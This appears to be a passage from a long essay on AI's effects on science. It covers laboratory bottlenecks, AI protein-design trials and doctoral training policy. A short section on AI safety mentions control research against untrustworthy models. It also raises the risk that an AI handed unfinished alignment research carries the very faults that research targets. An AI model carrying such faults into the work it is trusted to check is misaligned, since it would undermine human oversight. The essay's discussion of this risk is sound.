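The rest of the students were neutral or didn't know. Angelini and Lyrvall used a statistical method to group students with similar patterns of answers. The largest group, 44 percent, was fairly comfortable with AI for literature but much less so for writing, analysis and experiments. Another 34 percent disliked using AI for any of the tasks, 16 percent were happy to use it for all of them, and 7 percent mostly answered that they didn't know. Students in their first two years had much the same attitudes as those further along.

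The students chose to take part, so the percentages may not hold for doctoral students in general. Discomfort with a use of AI also doesn't stop people from relying on it when they are in a hurry. The survey took place about a year before AI agents could carry out a whole particle-physics analysis, so attitudes may have changed a lot since.

Many of these students seem to want to keep the work they see as their own contribution, and that work probably teaches them a lot. Letting AI read the literature for them is riskier than it looks, because a student who has read mostly summaries may be good at analysing data and still not notice when an AI's paper repackages old ideas, as Claude's paper on black holes did.

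## Laboratories, data and new research fields

Even an AI that reasons better than any scientist still needs measurements from laboratories, instruments and datasets to test its conclusions. By making ideas very easy to generate, AI could make good laboratories more valuable, even as it makes some scientists' skills less valuable.

### How cheap thinking changes the value of a laboratory

Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, with 60 spent on thinking and coding and 40 on experiments. If AI does the thinking and coding instantly and for nothing, the project takes 40 weeks, which is 2.5 times as fast. Even better AI reasoning can't shorten it further, because only the experiments are left. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If *p* is the share of time spent on thinking, *a* is how many times faster AI makes the thinking, and *L* is how many times faster the laboratory becomes, then

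speed-up = 1 ÷ (p/a + (1 − p)/L)

| | Thinking and coding | Experiments | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 60 weeks | 40 weeks | 100 weeks | 1 |
| Laboratory twice as fast | 60 weeks | 20 weeks | 80 weeks | 1.25 |
| Free thinking | 0 | 40 weeks | 40 weeks | 2.5 |
| Both | 0 | 20 weeks | 20 weeks | 5 |

The faster laboratory saves 20 weeks per project, which is a fifth of the project's length before AI and half of it afterwards. For a team that does one project after another, doubling laboratory throughput adds 0.13 projects a year before AI and 1.3 afterwards. If each project is worth as much as before, the investment has a residual value of 10. If the increase in research makes each extra project worth only a fifth as much, the residual value is 2.

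The example assumes that the team never thinks and experiments at the same time. If the team plans its next project while the current one is in the laboratory, the 60 weeks of thinking limit its speed today, and a faster laboratory doesn't help until AI removes that thinking time. The example also assumes that people have nothing left to do. If setting goals and checking results still took five weeks, AI would make the project 2.2 times as fast, and doubling laboratory throughput would then multiply the speed by another 1.8.

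Most importantly, AI sometimes reduces the number of experiments needed, although the example assumes it doesn't. Griffin, Wallace and colleagues (2024) write in *A new golden age of discovery*, a Google DeepMind essay, that working out one protein's structure by X-ray crystallography can take years and cost about $100,000. DeepMind's AlphaFold database offers 200 million predicted structures for free. AI can also narrow down what to test. DeepMind's AlphaMissense model classified 89 percent of 71 million possible small changes to human proteins as probably harmful or probably harmless, so laboratories can first test the changes most likely to cause disease.

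If AI cut the experiments in the example from 40 weeks to 10, the same laboratory could handle four times as many projects. A government with a fixed list of questions would then need less laboratory space, but one with more good questions than it could afford to study might want more. Griffin and colleagues think demand for science is practically limitless. An AI company has a commercial interest in that view, but it fits the history of DNA sequencing, where laboratories responded to an enormous fall in costs by sequencing far more DNA.

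### What OpenAI's protein designs still needed

In November 2026, OpenAI reported a test of GPT-6.2 on designing minibinders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes how the model designed the proteins' shapes using reasoning and code. Specialised biology models then helped to supply the amino-acid sequences and choose which candidates to test. OpenAI's partner Onava made and tested 322 candidates for five targets, and 35 (10.9 percent) bound, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026). Eighteen of the 35 were for one target, and only one was for another.

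Some scientists suspect that language models partly reproduce protein data they saw in training, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets*. OpenAI counters that its model proposed two sequences for the same new shape, that the sequences differed at 44 positions, and that both showed signs of binding. Finding out whether either sequence worked required a laboratory.

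Better protein designs can partly replace laboratory capacity. If every design had a 10.9 percent chance of binding, a laboratory would need to test 26 designs for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that works. At 35.1 percent, it would need to test only seven. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview reached the higher rate in a test where it worked on one target at a time. The two rates come from different companies and aren't directly comparable, because Claude used specialised models to generate its designs and success rates depend on the targets, how strictly a team filters its candidates and what it counts as binding.

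Across the Anthropic test, 354 of 1,320 designs bound their targets, with at least one success for 14 of the 15 targets. None of the 90 designs for the remaining target, a bacterial protein, met the test's standard for binding. Diario TI's *Claude dirige campañas de diseño proteico con herramientas abiertas* notes that computer scores had not predicted such failures well. The laboratory tests therefore provided information that the software had not.

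The test also shows the bottleneck moving from design to laboratory testing. Claude had one or two days to do design work that used to take a specialist weeks or months, but laboratory testing still takes weeks. If design once took six weeks and testing took four, cutting design to two days would make the project 2.3 times as fast, close to the limit of 2.5 times if design took no time at all.

Binding to its target is only the first of many tests for a designed protein. In October 2026 the investment research firm Citrini described using an unreleased version of Claude to design proteins against scorpion venom. Claude produced 318,484 designs in 64 hours, according to Infobae's *Una firma de inversión aseguró que la IA de Anthropic diseñó un* (2026). Laboratories tested 211 of them, or about one in 1,500, and 17 bound to a toxin. Nobody had yet tested whether any of the 17 neutralises the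 venom, even in cells. Andreas Laustsen-Kiel, who works on antibodies at the Technical University of Denmark, said that finding something that binds to a toxin is relatively easy and the hard part is turning it into a medicine.

### Slow experiments and long-running data

Doubling a laboratory's throughput can mean finishing each test in half the time or running twice as many at once. Either may be possible for a protein-binding test. But testing whether a treatment prevents a disease for ten years takes ten years, so more money can only pay for more tests at once. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a drought-resistant crop, which breeders have to grow for one or more seasons in different climates, however quickly AI designed it. They also warn that if AI tailors treatments to ever smaller groups of patients, researchers will struggle to find enough people for each trial. A shortage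 of volunteers could then limit research more than a shortage of laboratories.

Data on slow processes are worth collecting before AI can make full use of them. A study of ageing that follows the same people for 20 years will finish in 2047 if it starts in 2027. If researchers wait until 2035 for an AI to plan it, it will finish in 2055, however quickly the AI analyses the data. A commenter on Vladimir Nesov's *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025), an essay about AI safety, makes the same point against people who think AI will make today's ageing research irrelevant.

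Researchers may collect the wrong data. AI research in 2035 might require a blood measurement that nobody thought to make in 2027. Freezing some of the blood costs little and would let a later laboratory make that measurement. Data can also prove useful in ways that nobody planned. AlphaFold was trained on protein structures that laboratories had been depositing in a public archive since the 1970s, long before anyone could have trained such a model.

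Data on much of the world are still scarce, and Griffin and colleagues give the soil, the deep ocean, the atmosphere and the informal economy as examples. Records of failed experiments are also valuable because, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, an AI with access only to public data may propose an experiment that a company has already tried and abandoned in private. If a fifth of proposed experiments had already failed in this way, sharing the records would let laboratories do 25 percent more new ones at no extra cost.

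### Instruments, robots and equipment built for human hands

AI can help universities get more out of instruments they already own. To check whether they have made the right compound, chemists often use nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which shows how a molecule's hydrogen atoms are arranged, and a second machine that measures purity and mass. Each run takes a few minutes, but a contract laboratory's report on one sample took four days, mainly because other work came up. Anthropic gave the raw files to Claude Opus 5, which returned results close to the laboratory's own in 23 and 19 minutes. One sample is too few to judge reliability, but it shows that the instrument isn't always what slows a laboratory down. Claude also worked out the second machine's undocumented file format, which suggests that old equipment with closed software may remain useful.

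Very large instruments can take decades to build. Construction of ITER, an international fusion reactor, began in 2013, and its first plasma experiments will not start before the mid-2030s. If governments wait for AI to identify which instruments are needed, they may have excellent theories by 2040 but no way to test them. AI can still help researchers make good use of scarce machine time. For example, Google DeepMind and a Swiss university trained an AI to control the shape of the plasma in a simulated reactor.

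In a self-driving laboratory, robots carry out experiments while AI analyses the results and chooses what to try next. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a plan prepared for the US Department of Energy, describes the first such laboratories as narrow, tuned by hand and hard to connect to each other. Newer ones can work together more easily. But in the best-known cases where laboratory experiments confirmed an AI-generated hypothesis, people had chosen the problem and carried out the experiments. As of July 2026, no AI system had made a truly new discovery and confirmed it by experiment without human help. In one robotic search for new materials, the researchers later had to correct their claims because the compounds they had called novel were new only to the software that predicted them.

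Equipment is most likely to become obsolete if its output depends on a person's speed or dexterity. Examples include manual pipettes, microscopes with hand-turned controls, glove boxes and long rows of benches. Sequencers and spectrometers are less at risk because a robot can load them as well as a person can. A building's power supply, ventilation, cold storage and protection against dangerous organisms are also useful whether people or robots work there.

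If robots with good general-purpose hands arrive first, they could use today's equipment, whereas purpose-built machines would replace it. Buying conventional equipment is therefore risky, but so is buying automation early, because a narrow first-generation system may become obsolete before a good manual microscope does. A university can avoid both risks by paying a commercial laboratory to run experiments ordered over the internet. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues consider this a credible option now, though students who only send instructions to a distant laboratory won't pick up the tacit knowledge of the people working there.

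### Public programmes for automated laboratories and data

The main American programme is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* page describes a plan to connect supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets in one platform. The first awards, worth $320 million, included 14 projects on robotics, automated laboratories and AI control of large experiments, according to insideHPC's *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science* (2025). The awards also paid for the American Science Cloud, through which laboratories and companies will prepare the department's scientific data for AI and use that data.

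In March 2026 the Energy Department offered another $293 million for work on more than 20 national challenges (*Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission*, 2026). MeriTalk reports that one challenge is to build autonomous laboratories run by AI. In July the department selected 278 projects for award negotiations, according to The Quantum Insider's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). An even split of the full $293 million would give each project about $1.05 million, enough to pay for a small team but only a small part of a robotic laboratory.

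The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced in July that partners had promised over $800 million more. That total includes direct funding, computing credits, cloud services, access to AI models and expertise. Many of these contributions make the thinking part of research cheaper, but the bottleneck calculation suggests that the money for experiments will matter more.

Private companies are building faster. One start-up, Periodic Labs, raised $300 million in its first large funding round, slightly more than the department offered in March, and another, Lila Sciences, has raised about $500 million. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues note that several of the best-funded companies have published little peer-reviewed evidence that their systems work. These companies will probably keep their most valuable data private, so public money is likely to do more good if it is spent on open datasets and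 shared instruments than on copying what the companies are building.

### Research that people start and AI finishes

A new field can take a decade to train its first supervisors, and AI may automate research before then. Nesov argues that starting new lines of research is still worthwhile in alignment, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. AI will be able to continue any line of research that people have begun, but people can direct that work well only if they already understand it. An unfinished research programme gives them specific questions to hand over, so they rely less on AI's judgement about what to study.

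Nesov applies this especially to agent foundations, the mathematical theory of systems that have goals and make decisions, which might take decades to become useful with human effort alone. Even a few months of progress before the handover could improve the instructions, so the argument, unlike the usual case for long projects, doesn't depend on forecasts of early AI being wrong.

The weaknesses of current AI give the argument some support. The agents that attempted two unpublished research questions lacked the judgement to pursue their own early hypotheses. Notes on which approaches looked promising and why others had failed might have helped them.

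Researchers had worked on predicting protein structures for decades before AlphaFold largely solved the problem. They had defined a clear question, built an archive of known structures and set up a regular contest to predict unpublished ones. This groundwork seems to have helped AI more than physical theories of how proteins fold did. Founders of a new field might therefore do well to start with its questions, data and tests. One commenter on Nesov's essay similarly advises first working on ways to check an approach and establishing whether it can succeed at all.

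Deep theory may still take too much time from other work. Another commenter points out that time spent on it can't be spent testing existing AI systems or working on regulation, and estimates that early AI makes long-term research about ten times less useful. That could happen if, for example, there is a 50 percent chance that anyone will have AI continue the programme, and a 20 percent chance that AI would have missed the idea without the human groundwork. The groundwork would then be worth 10 percent of the finished programme, so it would be a better use of time than a short project only if the finished programme were worth more than ten times as much as that project. The commenter also suspects that theorists like Nesov's argument because it justifies what they already do.

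Whoever controls the computing power may decide whether AI continues a research programme. One commenter argues that if a company's leaders don't respect a programme, their AI agents are unlikely to pursue it, though the agents might recognise its value on their own. Others reply that several companies have enough computing power, and only one of them needs to sell access to a good model for the research to continue. Sceptics answer that companies will keep most of their computing power for themselves once AI can speed up their own research, and may stop selling models that could be dangerous.

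The evidence from 2026 is closer to the sceptics' view. AI companies keep their strongest models for internal use, and in August Anthropic was blocking life-science research in its most capable model because the same abilities could help someone make a biological weapon. But the Purdue experiment showed that a small team can do a lot with ordinary subscriptions, so outsiders could probably continue a neglected programme, though more slowly than the companies could.

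Passing on unfinished work could also do harm. If a theory rests on a mistake, thousands of AI copies working from the same notes might build on it before anyone noticed. The commenter who raised this objection would rather give AI less but better guidance, focused on methods and verification. Another precaution is to have some copies work without the notes and compare the results. This would take extra computing power but would test whether the human groundwork helped or hurt.

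### Building AI safety under short forecasts

Many people in AI safety expect powerful AI soon, so they have had to decide what is worth building in a few years. Some of their work can be useful quickly, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models) and control (ways to limit the damage an untrustworthy model could do). Agent foundations research takes much longer to become useful. Commenters on Nesov's essay also suggest postponing engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering cheap, and learning to supervise large numbers of AI agents.

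Another problem in AI safety is that the AI that continues the research may have the faults the research is meant to correct. Protein chemistry mostly doesn't have this problem, because a designer can test whether a protein binds without trusting the AI that designed it. There may be no comparable test of a proposed method for controlling AI more capable than any that exists. Handing unfinished alignment research over to AI therefore requires more people who can check the results, even if AI makes all the progress.

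Planning only for early AI could leave a field short of researchers if AI comes late. At the 7 percent annual hazard used earlier, there is about a one-in-three chance that AI takes more than 15 years to arrive. By then, researchers who had switched from neighbouring fields would need successors. Training 50 doctoral students would cost about $15 million, a modest price for insurance against a shortage. The students could also contribute to the research while they train.

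### Research institutions in low-income countries

Cheap AI could replace some of what universities in poor countries do. A health ministry that can't find a statistician could have AI analyse its survey, and a lecturer without access to specialists abroad could get an explanation of a new method within minutes. How much AI speeds up research depends on what is scarce. If a shortage of experts means that thinking takes 80 percent of a project's time, AI that cut this time to zero would make the project five times as fast. If experiments take 70 percent of the time, because reagents arrive late and repairs take months, eliminating the other 30 percent would make the project only 1.4 times as fast.

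A country with poor laboratories could gain from AI and still fall further behind. If AI makes projects in other countries 2.5 times as fast but its own only 1.4 times as fast, its research output will fall by more than 40 percent relative to theirs. In such a country, a repair technician or a reliable supplier might speed up research more than a better AI model would.

The scorpion project shows how AI research can bypass local institutions and why it may still need them. Scorpions sting about 1.2 million people a year and kill more than 3,250, mostly children. Infobae reports that the toxins came from species in Mexico, Brazil, North Africa and the Middle East, but an American AI company's model designed the proteins, and a Swiss and an American company tested them. Not all the affected countries are poor, but the same could easily happen with diseases of the poorest countries. The next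 steps include testing the proteins on toxins taken directly from venom. Any treatment would also need trials in places where scorpions sting people, run by doctors who know how to treat the stings.

Local data may gain value in the same way. Farmers can't use another country's soil survey to choose their crops, and if a drug trial leaves out whole populations, doctors may give them the wrong dose. Tomašev and colleagues note that distrust and distance from research sites make it hard to recruit under-represented groups. A trusted local hospital can help with both problems, which AI can't do from abroad.

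But the hospital may not share in the profits. Tomašev and colleagues propose contracts that automatically pay data suppliers a share of the revenue from any resulting treatment. They expect disputes over how much each dataset contributed, and a small hospital would be at a disadvantage against a drug company's lawyers. A group of hospitals, or a national institute acting for them, could bargain better.

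Local staff also have to judge whether AI's advice suits local conditions. An answer can be scientifically correct but depend on a refrigerator that loses power every afternoon. In Sierra Leone, students learned a good deal of mathematics from an AI tutor in lessons led by teachers. This suggests that AI and local staff can work well together, although a school is a much easier setting than a research institute.

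Access to AI may be the first obstacle. The subscriptions behind the Purdue agents cost $9,600 a year, a small expense for an American laboratory but many times the average income in the poorest countries. Free access would help only if companies offered it in those countries, and Caraiani complained that even Romanian institutions could not apply for it.

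## What happens when the training of researchers stops and restarts

A university can stop training scientists within days but takes years to restart, so a government that stops now can't quickly undo the decision if AI takes over most research later than expected. Mathematics professors at Dartmouth College learned on 6 November 2026 that their department would admit no new doctoral students for 2027–28, according to Cover News's *“感到震惊”，顶尖名校宣布暂停数学博士招生* (2026). The application deadline was more than five weeks away, and nobody will read the applications that had already arrived. Even if Dartmouth admits students again the following year, they won't finish until about 2033.

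Option value is the value of keeping a choice open while the right choice is uncertain. A programme that admits one more class can still close next year, so a funder can keep both choices open by paying for that class. A closed programme can reopen, but by then it may have lost supervisors, courses and applicants. Staying open has option value because it avoids the risk of those losses. If a programme could reopen quickly and cheaply, a funder would lose much less by closing it and waiting for better forecasts.

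### A five-year halt

A hypothetical field graduates 100 researchers a year, and each works for 30 years, so the field has 3,000 researchers. Training takes five years. Universities admit nobody from 2027 to 2031, then go back to admitting 100 a year.

| Years | New graduates each year | Retirements each year | Researchers at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2031 | 100 | 100 | 3,000 |
| 2032–2036 | 0 | 100 | 2,500 |
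| 2037–2061 | 100 | 100 | 2,500 |
| 2062–2066 | 100 | 0 | 3,000 |

The halt in training doesn't change the number of researchers for the first five years, because students who started earlier keep graduating. The field then shrinks by 500 people, or 17 percent, and stays at that size for 25 years. It recovers only when the people who were not trained would have retired.

Larger classes could close the gap sooner. With 150 students a year, the field would be back to 3,000 researchers by 2046. But in 2036 its 2,500 researchers would have 750 students to supervise, 80 percent more per researcher than before the halt. The first new students would also have no older students to learn from. In *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, a survey by Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), one respondent reported getting a first research project because an older student needed help with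 tedious calculations. The older student remained a mentor throughout the respondent's doctorate.

If everyone retired five years later, the number of researchers would never fall below 3,000, though in 2036 nobody would be in the first five years of their career. The field could also bring back people who had left, or hire from abroad if other countries had kept training researchers.

### The cost of guessing wrong

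At $53,000 per student per year, the rate for an American graduate fellowship, the halt saves $133 million. Discounted at 3 percent a year, the savings are worth $116 million in 2027. Suppose each researcher's work is worth $50,000 a year to society beyond what it costs, and nothing once AI can do most research. The table shows the regret from each choice, which is how much worse its outcome is than that of the choice that turns out to be best.

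| AI does most research from | Regret after a halt | Regret after continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 0 | $116 million |
| 2049 | $129 million | 0 |
| Never | $285 million | 0 |

If AI will arrive in either 2032 or 2049, a halt is the better bet only when the chance of 2032 is above 53 percent. If AI will arrive in 2032 or never, that chance must be above 71 percent. A constant hazard of 7 percent a year gives only a 30 percent chance of arrival within five years, but a hazard of 20 percent gives 63 percent. Someone who expects AI very soon, and thinks scientists will then be worthless, could therefore reasonably favour a halt.

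The answer depends heavily on the assumed $50,000, which is far below what Jones and Summers's average returns would imply for a researcher. A higher figure would strengthen the case for continuing, while a higher training cost would weaken it. A Dartmouth mathematics professor told a Chinese newspaper that one doctorate there costs at least $500,000 over five years, though the basis for the estimate is unclear. At that cost, an 11 percent chance that AI arrives in 2032 rather than 2049 would be enough to justify the halt. If researchers kept 30 percent of their value after AI arrived, however, training them would roughly break even even with arrival in 2032.

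A partial cut preserves much of the ability to expand training again later. If the field admitted 30 students a year during the five years, it would spend about $35 million and shrink to 2,650 researchers. It would still have experienced supervisors, running courses and older students who could help new ones. The first 30 places in each class therefore do more to preserve that ability than the last 30. However, the students bear part of the risk, because if AI automates research early, they will have spent up to five years preparing for careers that no longer exist.

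### What past losses of researchers did

The best historical evidence comes from *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016), which compared what happened to university science departments when the Nazi government dismissed their scientists and when Allied bombs later destroyed their buildings. Most of the dismissed scientists were Jewish, and bombers did not choose departments for the quality of their research, so this comparison comes closer to showing cause and effect than one between departments that shrank for ordinary reasons.

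When a department lost 10 percent of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations and stayed lower in the long run. Losing 10 percent of its buildings lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect did not last. Losing star scientists did much more damage, which Waldinger attributes to their importance in attracting other good researchers.

If the effect grew in proportion to the loss, losing 17 percent of a field would lower its output by about a third of a standard deviation. A halt in admissions would probably do less damage at first, because it keeps out beginners and leaves the stars in place. But some of those beginners would have become stars, and nobody could know which ones.

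Waldinger's result about buildings is also a weak reason to neglect laboratories today, since much of modern science needs more elaborate equipment than German departments had in the 1940s. *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021) describes research on explosions, fires and floods at research institutions, which found that scientists who lost specialised equipment had a substantial and lasting drop in output.

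When the Soviet Union collapsed, many leading mathematicians emigrated. The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran found that mathematicians who stayed behind became less productive if a very good co-author had left. In the United States, mathematicians who worked on the same subjects as the newcomers published less, apparently because the number of jobs hardly grew. A field that trained unusually large classes after a halt could have the same shortage of jobs. The new graduates would fill the gap only if universities had kept the money for the missing researchers' posts.

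Even a short interruption in funding can drive people out for good. Wei Yang Tham and colleagues studied American laboratories that depended on a single major NIH grant. When renewal came more than 30 days late, people working in the laboratory became 3 percentage points (about 40 percent) more likely to have no job in the United States, even though the money eventually arrived in most cases. Roughly half of those without a US job seemed to have left the country permanently.

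In each of these cases, losing a scientist meant losing research, because no machine could take over. A department with very capable AI might lose a tenth of its staff and still publish more than before, so we can't use the historical effects to predict how much research a shrinking field would produce. They are more useful for predicting what happens to human expertise. The departments Waldinger studied hadn't recovered in the long run, even though universities could hire again. AI that did the research wouldn't by itself bring back people who could judge it.

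### Fewer new doctoral students

In 2025, 46,264 people started full-time doctorates in science, engineering and health at American universities, 9.9 percent fewer than in 2024, according to NCSES figures reported by 周 (2026) in *美国博士新生骤降10%，特朗普动摇美国人才根基？*. New enrollment fell by 16.2 percent among students on temporary visas and by 4.4 percent among citizens and permanent residents. These visa holders account for about three-quarters of the decline. Total doctoral enrollment still reached a record 315,098 because the larger classes from earlier years were still enrolled.

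Admissions for autumn 2026 fell again, by 15 percent across 55 members of the Association of American Universities (AAU), a group of leading research universities. At the group's public universities, domestic admissions fell by 13 percent even though domestic applications rose by 2 percent, according to *U of A reports 1% increase in Ph.D. admissions amid nationwide decline*. Applications from abroad, however, fell by 21 percent across the group, according to Diario Libre's *Universidades de EE. UU. registran merma del 15 % en admisiones* (2026).

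University leaders mainly blame unpredictable federal funding for the fall in graduate admissions. By April 2026, NIH had terminated 1,392 grants with about $539 million unspent, though it later restored some of them. MIT expected to take nearly 20 percent fewer graduate students, a drop of about 500, according to World Journal's *美研究型大學錄取博士生減少 科學界出現警訊* (2026). The astronomy department at the University of Washington, which usually admits about four of its 400 applicants, admitted none. The University of Arizona protected its doctoral programmes instead. Its international applications fell 26 percent, but it admitted only 1 percent fewer international students.

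AI had little chance to affect these figures. Most students who started in autumn 2026 had applied the previous winter, before AI disproved the unit distance conjecture in May and long before the results on Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. Applications for autumn 2027, many of them due in December 2026, will be the first to follow those results. Even then, a loss of interest in doctorates may be hard to see, because if AI reduces the number of entry-level jobs, some graduates will apply when they can't find work.

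AI's influence is clearer in computer science. American graduate programmes in the subject lost 27.1 percent of their students in two years, and undergraduate programmes lost 18.4 percent, according to Rembert's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs*. Graduate enrolment across all subjects fell by only 1.6 percent in autumn 2026, so general budget cuts can't easily explain the larger drop in computer science. Companies have cut many entry-level coding jobs as AI has improved. But the preliminary data include no information about international students, so visa policy could explain part of the graduate decline. The data also combine master's and doctoral students, and most master's students don't intend to become researchers.

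The pauses in mathematics admissions have several possible causes. George Washington University paused admissions to five doctoral programmes, including mathematics, for 2026–27 to make sure it could pay its existing students. It plans to offer funded places in mathematics again in the next cycle. Dartmouth says it paused admissions to review its mathematics department. The professor who estimated the cost of a doctorate there blamed weaker federal support for theory and the administration's change of priorities, but also said that AI was undermining the traditional way of training mathematicians. This is a single anonymous account, and the professor didn't claim that AI was the main reason. Dartmouth's programme normally takes seven to nine students a year, so skipping a year's admissions saves about $4 million by the professor's estimate.

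### What early-career mathematicians expect

Brandenberger and colleagues, the three MIT students, surveyed 268 early-career mathematicians at nearly 60 institutions, most of them in the United States. About 85 percent were graduate students and 15 percent were postdocs, and most of the group worked in pure mathematics.

Of the 266 people who answered the question, 69.9 percent said that over the previous couple of months they had become less likely to continue in academic mathematics. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge reports that 9 percent had become more likely to. VietNamNet's higher figure of about 76 percent seems to come from a different question, about whether AI would make it harder to get a tenure-track job, the usual route to a permanent post.

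| Question | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of staying in academic mathematics | 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Getting a tenure-track job | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

According to Aaj Tak's *क्या भविष्य में खत्म हो जाएगी गणितज्ञों की नौकरी?* (2026), 69 percent of respondents worried that research funding would move to private AI companies, and 59 percent doubted that mathematics would still be a rewarding career in ten years. One respondent imagined an administrator choosing between a postdoc at $40,000 a year and $2,000 of AI use for a professor. Among respondents with AI subscriptions, 62 percent paid at least part of the cost themselves.

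DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that more than half of respondents said they would leave if explaining and absorbing AI's proofs became mathematicians' main creative work. This weakens the hope that today's students will go on to check AI research, since many of them chose mathematics for other reasons. The job might attract different people instead. One respondent expected mathematics to draw "a different crowd" once AI solved the problems, and another was relaxed about the change because "I just wanted to know".

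The percentages probably overstate pessimism among young mathematicians as a whole. The three students circulated the survey through departmental mailing lists, group chats and word of mouth, so the response rate is unknown, and worried people had more reason to reply. The survey ran from 17 September, nine days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, to 8 October. Nearly all the answers came in before OpenAI released hundreds more results on 6 October. Brandenberger and colleagues call the survey an informal temperature check and warn that opinions are changing quickly.

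In July, by contrast, Understanding AI spoke to more than 20 mathematicians at their international congress, and many were optimistic about AI's effect on their own work, at least in the near future. They included prominent professors and incoming graduate students, and professors with permanent jobs have less to fear. The difference may therefore be due as much to who answered as to what happened between July and September.

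The main question also measured only the direction of the change, not its size. Someone whose chance of staying fell from 80 to 75 percent would give the same answer as someone whose chance fell from 80 to 10 percent. If everyone who reported a change had moved by 10 percentage points, the share expected to stay would have fallen by only about 6 points. To find out how many will leave, someone would have to contact the same people again in a few years.

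### How a forecast can shrink a field

People can stop training as researchers because they expect AI to replace them, even if AI can't. Suppose a student gives up $50,000 a year in pay during a five-year doctorate, or $250,000 in total. Afterwards, a research career is worth $15,000 a year more to the student than the alternative, counting both pay and enjoyment. The doctorate is worthwhile over a 30-year career, which brings a gain of $450,000, but the student needs almost 17 years of work to break even. A student who starts in 2027 and expects research careers to end in 2045 would expect only 13 years of work and a gain of $195,000, and so would be better off choosing something else.

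If half the students in the example field reasoned this way for ten years, the field would train 500 fewer researchers, the same shortfall as in the five-year halt. This would happen without any government deciding to stop training, and the forecast might still be wrong. If hospitals had followed Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, they would now have even fewer of them.

Universities can react to expectations in the same way. The Trump administration has proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by about 54.7 percent in 2027, but the budget fell by only 0.9 percent in 2026. Caltech still cut its intake of graduate students by 40 percent, which its graduate dean attributed to uncertainty about funding rather than to actual cuts. A university may be just as cautious if it expects AI to make its graduates unemployable, or expects its funders to think so.

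Expecting AI to automate research can also lead people to do less of it now. One mathematician in the MIT students' survey had lost the incentive to work on at least two projects, fearing that AI would solve a known problem after a person had spent two months on it. Others had become reluctant to discuss unfinished work or to list open questions in their papers. New students rely on these conversations and lists to find problems, so training may get worse even in departments that don't cut student places.

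Forecasts of when students will leave are mostly guesses. *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?*, from Washington University in St. Louis, suggests that graduate enrolment may not fall for five to seven years, because academia changes slowly. In *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, a graduate student writing as tasmin worries that early-career mathematicians will leave in large numbers within five years. Both focus on what young people will choose, but Dartmouth suspended admissions while students were still applying.

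A decline in the number of doctoral students may partly correct itself. Fewer graduates mean less competition for jobs, which makes a doctorate more attractive to the next students. The correction is slow because new students take five years to graduate. It also works only if employers keep the jobs open instead of giving the work to AI. Popular programmes have many more applicants than places. At the University of Washington, the number of astronomy applicants could fall by 90 percent and still leave ten for each of the usual four places. However, the first to stop applying might be those with the best alternatives, including some who would have become the strongest scientists.

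## Changing doctoral training, hiring and funding

Universities and funders can shorten the doctorate, change what it teaches, fund it differently, or change the criteria for hiring young researchers. Some conferences and universities changed their rules in autumn 2026, but it is too early to know the results.

### Shorter doctorates and earlier exits

A three-year doctorate puts a scientist to work two years sooner than a five-year one, which matters most if AI arrives early. The table uses the earlier worked example, in which a doctorate yields benefits until year 40 but loses all its value once AI can do most research. Shorter training might also produce weaker researchers, so the last column shows how much less useful they would have to be each year to cancel the gain from starting sooner.

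| Yearly hazard of AI's arrival | Gain from finishing in three years | Drop in usefulness that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 9% |
| 0.07 | 23% | 19% |
| 0.20 | 58% | 37% |

The funder also saves $106,000 per student at the National Science Foundation's rate. If researchers keep much of their value after AI arrives, the gain is closer to the figure in the top row. Most doctorates in Britain already take only three to four years, though students there usually specialise earlier.

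In a staged doctorate, students could earn a recognised qualification after two years and then decide whether to continue, knowing more about AI than when they started. The chance that AI will be able to automate research by then is 13 percent at the lower hazard rate and 33 percent at the higher one. If all students leave in that case and none leave otherwise, and each departure saves three years of support, the average saving per entering student is about $21,000 at the lower rate and $52,000 at the higher one.

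Many American programmes already give a master's degree to students who leave, but few treat the two-year point as a real decision about whether to continue. In *Free the PhD*, pracheeac, a life scientist who has worked at major American universities, writes that almost no one fails the qualifying exams that should test whether a student is ready for independent research. An early exit is also useful only if employers value the master's degree. The student should decide whether to leave, because a supervisor could otherwise use the two-year point to replace students with AI subscriptions.

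### Paying for training instead of labour

Research assistantships pay students for work that AI may soon do more cheaply, whereas fellowships pay for the training itself, as the National Science Foundation's fellowships and Britain's doctoral training grants already do. Among recent doctoral graduates in America, 42 percent depended mainly on assistantships or traineeships. If the same share of the country's 315,000 doctoral students in science, engineering and health do, moving them all to fellowships would cost about $7 billion a year. Research grants already pay most of that, so governments could redirect the money, but the grants would then fund less research.

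A smaller scheme could fund 10,000 doctorates a year at a cost of about $3 billion a year. Under the earlier assumptions, that would be enough to give almost every subfield at least three independent experts. Fellowships are useful when it is uncertain when AI might automate research, because a funder can change the number of new fellowships every year.

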